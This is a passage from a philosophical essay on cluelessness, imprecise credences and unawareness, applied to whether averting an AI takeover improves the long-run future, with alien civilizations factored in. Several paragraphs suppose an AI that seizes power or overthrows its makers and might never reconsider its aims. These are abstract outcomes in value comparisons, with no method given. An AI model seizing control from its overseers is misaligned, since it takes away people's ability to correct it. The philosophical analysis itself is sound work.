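Indifference can also give conflicting answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. Greaves imagines someone drawing a book from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is one half, but if they are red, blue, green and yellow, it is one quarter. The same happens when we compare civilizations. Suppose aliens are equally likely to be twice as good as humans or half as good. If we set the value of the human future at 1, aliens average (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 1.25, and seem better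 than us. But if we set the value of the alien future at 1, humans average 1.25 and seem better than aliens.

Greaves thinks such puzzles refute only an unrestricted principle of indifference. Doctors and statisticians rely on something like indifference all the time, and nobody doubts it for a coin they know nothing about. That seems right, but comparing humanity with an unknown species is much less like a coin toss than X and Y are.

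*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint about the value of preventing extinction, applies the principle to the future as a whole. It cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declines towards chance about five years out, and notes that population and climate projections rarely extend much beyond a century. We may therefore be entirely ignorant about whether life will be good millions of years from now. In that case, the preprint argues, we should assign equal probabilities to good and bad futures, so the expected value of the long-run future is zero. Preventing extinction would then do little good beyond saving the people who would have died, which makes it less cost-effective than certain global health charities. If human-directed and AI-run futures both had an expected value of zero, averting a takeover would have no expected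 long-run benefit either.

The preprint also examines a weaker form of ignorance, which is easier to accept. A poor forecasting record shows that we can't describe the distant future, but good and bad futures could still differ in likelihood. We have specific reasons for optimism, such as Brauner and Grosse-Holz's point that people rarely aim at what is bad, and for pessimism, such as the possible suffering of digital workers. We would need to weigh these reasons, and it would be a coincidence if they balanced to an expected value of exactly zero.

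### When no single probability seems right

Someone with precise probabilities can be very unsure about an AI-run future and still have a single value for m. If they think it has a 90% chance of being worth 0 and a 10% chance of being worth 2, then m is 0.2 and averting takeover gains 0.8, even though the AI might do twice as well as humans.

Greaves explores the idea that in complex cases we should have imprecise credences instead. A person's beliefs are then a set of probability assignments, none of which the evidence favours over the others. Each assignment gives its own value for m. Under a common rule called the maximality rule, one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment in the set.

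Suppose the assignments give values of 1 − m between 0.1 and 0.9. The gain from averting takeover then varies widely, but it is positive on every assignment, so averting takeover is better. If the values instead run from −0.1 to 0.9, at least one admissible assignment makes the AI's future slightly better than the human one, so the rule gives no verdict.

Having no verdict is different from having a tie, which any small benefit to one option would break. Adding 0.05 to a range of −0.1 to 0.9 gives −0.05 to 0.95, and the rule still gives no verdict. The added benefit would have to exceed 0.1, a tenth of everything a human-directed future is expected to achieve. On Bostrom's figures for the size of the future, saving the eight billion people alive today would fall far short of that.

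Greaves considers three views of what someone may do when different probability assignments favour different options: both options are permissible, neither is, or it is indeterminate whether either is. Greaves finds the third view the most promising explanation of why such choices feel uncomfortable. People feel free to just pick one of two equally good options, but they don't feel free to do that here. Greaves also takes seriously the sceptical answer that a rational person just settles on some probabilities and acts on them.

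### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Aliens are one reason the ranges may be wide. In 2024 Jim Buhler complained that even philosophers who argue for cluelessness understate our uncertainty by leaving aliens out. One of his examples was a 2021 paper by Andreas Mogensen on whether long-run effects undermine our judgements about which causes matter most. Buhler thought this omission made it easier for sceptics to reply that our beliefs needn't be so imprecise.

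Buhler's other example of an omission was considerations nobody has discovered yet. In 2025, he developed this example into a broader argument about unawareness. We are unaware of a possibility if we have never conceived of it, or only vaguely. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future would not have thought of promoting science, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. Buhler argues that we are probably in a similar position, and that possibilities we haven't thought of could determine whether our actions do more good than harm.

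Buhler gives reasons to expect unknown harms to exceed unknown benefits and reasons to expect the reverse, so we can't simply assume that they cancel out. The history of technology suggests that unforeseen harms tend to be larger than unforeseen benefits. But people may notice reasons for inaction more readily than reasons for action, which would leave more reasons for action undiscovered. Because these considerations differ in kind, we again face complex cluelessness.

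Anthony DiGiovanni has developed the argument furthest. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposed a version of expected value that takes unawareness into account and concluded that we can't use it to rank strategies. DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also called *Cluelessness*, reduced the argument to three premises:

- To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
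- If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
- Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts.

It follows that we are never justified in preferring one act to another because of its total consequences. We can still have other reasons to prefer it, such as honesty or compassion.

DiGiovanni applied this to aliens in a forum comment. Another user had written that they cared about all sentient beings and their descendants, but left out aliens "because of cluelessness". DiGiovanni replied that distrusting our best guess about aliens doesn't justify treating their contribution as zero. DiGiovanni added that, for anyone who accepts cluelessness, Riché's work implies that we can't call any intervention that affects existential risk net positive or net negative.

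Riché's figures alone don't imply this, because under them preventing extinction is still a gain. The gain is negative only if s·a is above 1, which requires a to be above about 1.2 when s is 84%. Riché considers such values possible but puts the average below 1. DiGiovanni's conclusion also requires that the evidence doesn't support any single average, and that at least one admissible assignment makes aliens that much better than us. This seems plausible to me for extinction, since we know so little about aliens. It matters much less for takeover, because aliens cancel out.

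### Is a best guess good enough?

Critics have replied that we always have to choose something, so we may as well act on our best guess. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason for choosing one option over the other. The worry about precise numbers is that we have no reason to pick one over many others, not that they are hard to produce.

A more modest reply is that intuitions about the long run need only be slightly better than chance. Skilled forecasters beat chance on political questions, so perhaps careful people can do slightly better than chance on AI. DiGiovanni counts this as weak evidence in favour of intuition, but also argues that our intuitions may systematically reflect something other than the truth, such as which hypotheses occur to us. It is unclear how to weigh these two considerations.

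DiGiovanni's argument may prove too much by implying that we are also clueless about more familiar decisions. Greaves observes that decisions about going to war, having children or choosing a job also involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, and most people don't feel paralysed by them. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree, because we understand the mechanisms involved in everyday decisions much better and have a record of success with them.

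But Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, points out that it is unclear when we understand a problem well enough to trust a best guess and when we have to suspend judgement. This "soft critique", as Buhler calls it, makes it harder to be confident that we must suspend judgement on every question about the long run, though it doesn't show that we can trust our best guesses on questions about AI takeover.

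In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 essays. The three judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning essays, but their minds had "not been significantly changed" (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*).

The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that the rule requiring every assignment to agree can rule out some options even when it can't choose between the main ones. Suppose a full effort to avert takeover gains between −0.1 and 0.9 compared with doing nothing, and a half-hearted effort gains half as much, minus 0.01 for waste. On every assignment, tossing a coin between full effort and no effort has an expected value 0.01 higher than the half-hearted effort. Preferring the coin toss to the half-hearted effort is therefore justified, which contradicts the claim that no preference is ever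 justified. Thornley also suggested choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one assignment. Clifton liked the argument but thought that being best on one assignment was very weak support for an option, since it might look terrible on another.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that the rule is too sensitive to outliers. If m ranges from 0.1 to 0.99, averting takeover is definitely better, but if it ranges from 0.1 to 1.01, there is no verdict. Vinding proposed measuring how strongly our beliefs favour an option. One formula divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by half the sum of their widths. With human control fixed at 1, the result is 1.02 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, so it changes only slightly when the range does. Clifton doubted that this would help much in practice, because the edges of the ranges are hopelessly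 vague.

Vinding's objection seems right to me, because it would be strange if one far-fetched assignment could cancel the agreement of all the others. But the objection won't much help someone who thinks many very different assignments are reasonable.

### What we can steer, and what seems plainly useful

If humanity's extinction would let aliens settle a galaxy, what they do there is among the effects of that extinction, even though nobody on Earth can improve their values. So it is a mistake to reply that we should base our decisions on our own civilization's future because we can't shape that of aliens.

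Our ability to steer the future gives some reason to expect more from humans than from an AI that has taken over because, as Christiano noted, people who keep control can think for longer. Buhler answers that keeping options open is good only if later generations use them well enough to outweigh any harm done along the way, and that we don't know whether they will. This weakens the argument, but humans might at least reconsider their aims, which an AI that had overthrown its makers might never do.

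The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that some safety work is plainly good in expectation. Byrnes imagined two equally skilled teams with an hour to prepare for a complicated new board game. One studies the rules and plans, while the other throws the rules away and watches television. The first team's plans might backfire, but Byrnes would still bet on that team. Likewise, it seems better for somebody to think about what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI's memory than for nobody to. Byrnes thought cluelessness was convincing only when a strong, specific argument for benefits was matched by an equally strong argument for harms, not when harm was merely possible.

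The other participant in the exchange believed that there are often strong stories for AI safety work doing good and for it doing harm. For example, research that brings an AI's values closer to ours might make extreme suffering more likely if it narrowly fails. The two agreed that some research is harmless on any plausible view and that some involves real trade-offs. They differed mainly over how much belongs in each group. Byrnes thought most technical safety work was harmless but suspected that AI policy work was riskier. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had reported that whenever he investigated an AI-related project, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good over the long run. He ended up funding mostly general work, such as building knowledge and training people.

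Byrnes's board-game analogy is a good argument against refusing to plan. But the players know the rules and what counts as winning, and nobody knows the rules for the next billion years. The analogy therefore works better for research with a narrow aim, such as preventing a particular malfunction, than for judging the whole future that follows.

People who accept cluelessness may still want to avert a takeover. A proposal called bracketing sets aside the consequences we are clueless about and decides by the rest. If we set aside the distant future, we have a clear reason to prevent a takeover, which might kill billions of people now alive. But different ways of dividing up the consequences can favour different acts. An essay by a writer using the name Impartial Partially proposed dividing them by person and considering the effects on each person for whom an act is clearly better or worse.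 DiGiovanni found this appealing but doubted that it would settle many decisions, since almost any act is good for some future people and bad for others.

### Does cancellation survive imprecise beliefs?

Aliens cancel out of 1 − m because they hold the same territory either way, even if we have no idea how good they are. Suppose human control of our territory is worth 1, AI control of it is worth m = 0.2, and what aliens do in their own territory is worth anything from −100 to 100. The total value then ranges from −99 to 101 under human control and from −99.8 to 100.2 under AI control. These ranges overlap almost completely, but human control is better by 0.8 whatever the aliens' actions are worth.

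We therefore have to compare the options within each assignment rather than compare their ranges. Greaves similarly points out that, with ordinary expected values, we can know which of two acts is better without knowing how good either one is. Vinding's formula doesn't account for this and would give only 0.004 here. Clifton criticized the formula on related grounds and suggested using the midpoint of the differences instead, which here is 0.8.

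Cancellation doesn't narrow the range of m, however. If at least one admissible assignment makes an AI-run future better than a human-directed one, the rule gives no verdict, even in a universe without aliens. On Barnett's arguments, m is close to 1, and on strongly suffering-focused views an AI could do better than humans by causing less suffering. Whether these possibilities raise the average above 1 on any admissible assignment is a matter of judgement. I doubt that they do for someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight and expects an AI that seizes power to be indifferent to both. But other people could reasonably include assignments that I would leave out.

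Aliens matter again if an act also changes the chance of extinction. Suppose a treaty that slows AI development lowers the chance of takeover by one percentage point, but disputes over enforcing it raise the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war by half a point. If m is 0.2, the lower chance of takeover gains 0.8% of the value of a human-directed future. If s·a could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9, the higher chance of war loses between 0.05% and 0.6% of that value, so the treaty is better than no treaty across the whole range. But if the treaty raised the chance of war by a full point, the net result would range from a loss of 0.4% to a gain of 0.7%, and we couldn't tell whether the treaty was better without narrowing the range for s·a.

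The same problem arises if humans and AI would treat aliens differently. In the earlier example based on Finnveden's simulation, a 1% change in how well aliens do was worth about 0.13. If we think aliens might do up to 1% better or worse beside humans than beside an AI, the value of averting takeover ranges from 0.67 to 0.93. If we think the difference might be up to 10% in either direction, the range is −0.53 to 2.13. The result becomes indeterminate once we think aliens might do more than about 6% worse beside humans than beside an AI.

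That is a large effect for neighbours whose territory lies mostly far from ours, so ordinary contact between civilizations probably doesn't undo the cancellation. Acausal trade is harder to dismiss. Wei Dai suggested that a civilization does most of its good or harm at a distance. If so, and if what it influences is worth 1,000 times as much as a human-directed future here, a difference of 0.08% in the wrong direction would cancel a gain of 0.8. DiGiovanni counts possible interactions with other universes among the things we understand too poorly to trust our intuitions about.

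Finally, work meant to avert a takeover might fail or even make one more likely. For instance, alignment research could speed up AI development by making AI more useful. If reasonable estimates of a project's effect range from lowering the chance of takeover by three percentage points to raising it by one, it's unclear whether the project is good or bad, even if everyone agrees that m is 0.2. Evidence about the project itself could narrow that range, even if we learned nothing about aliens.
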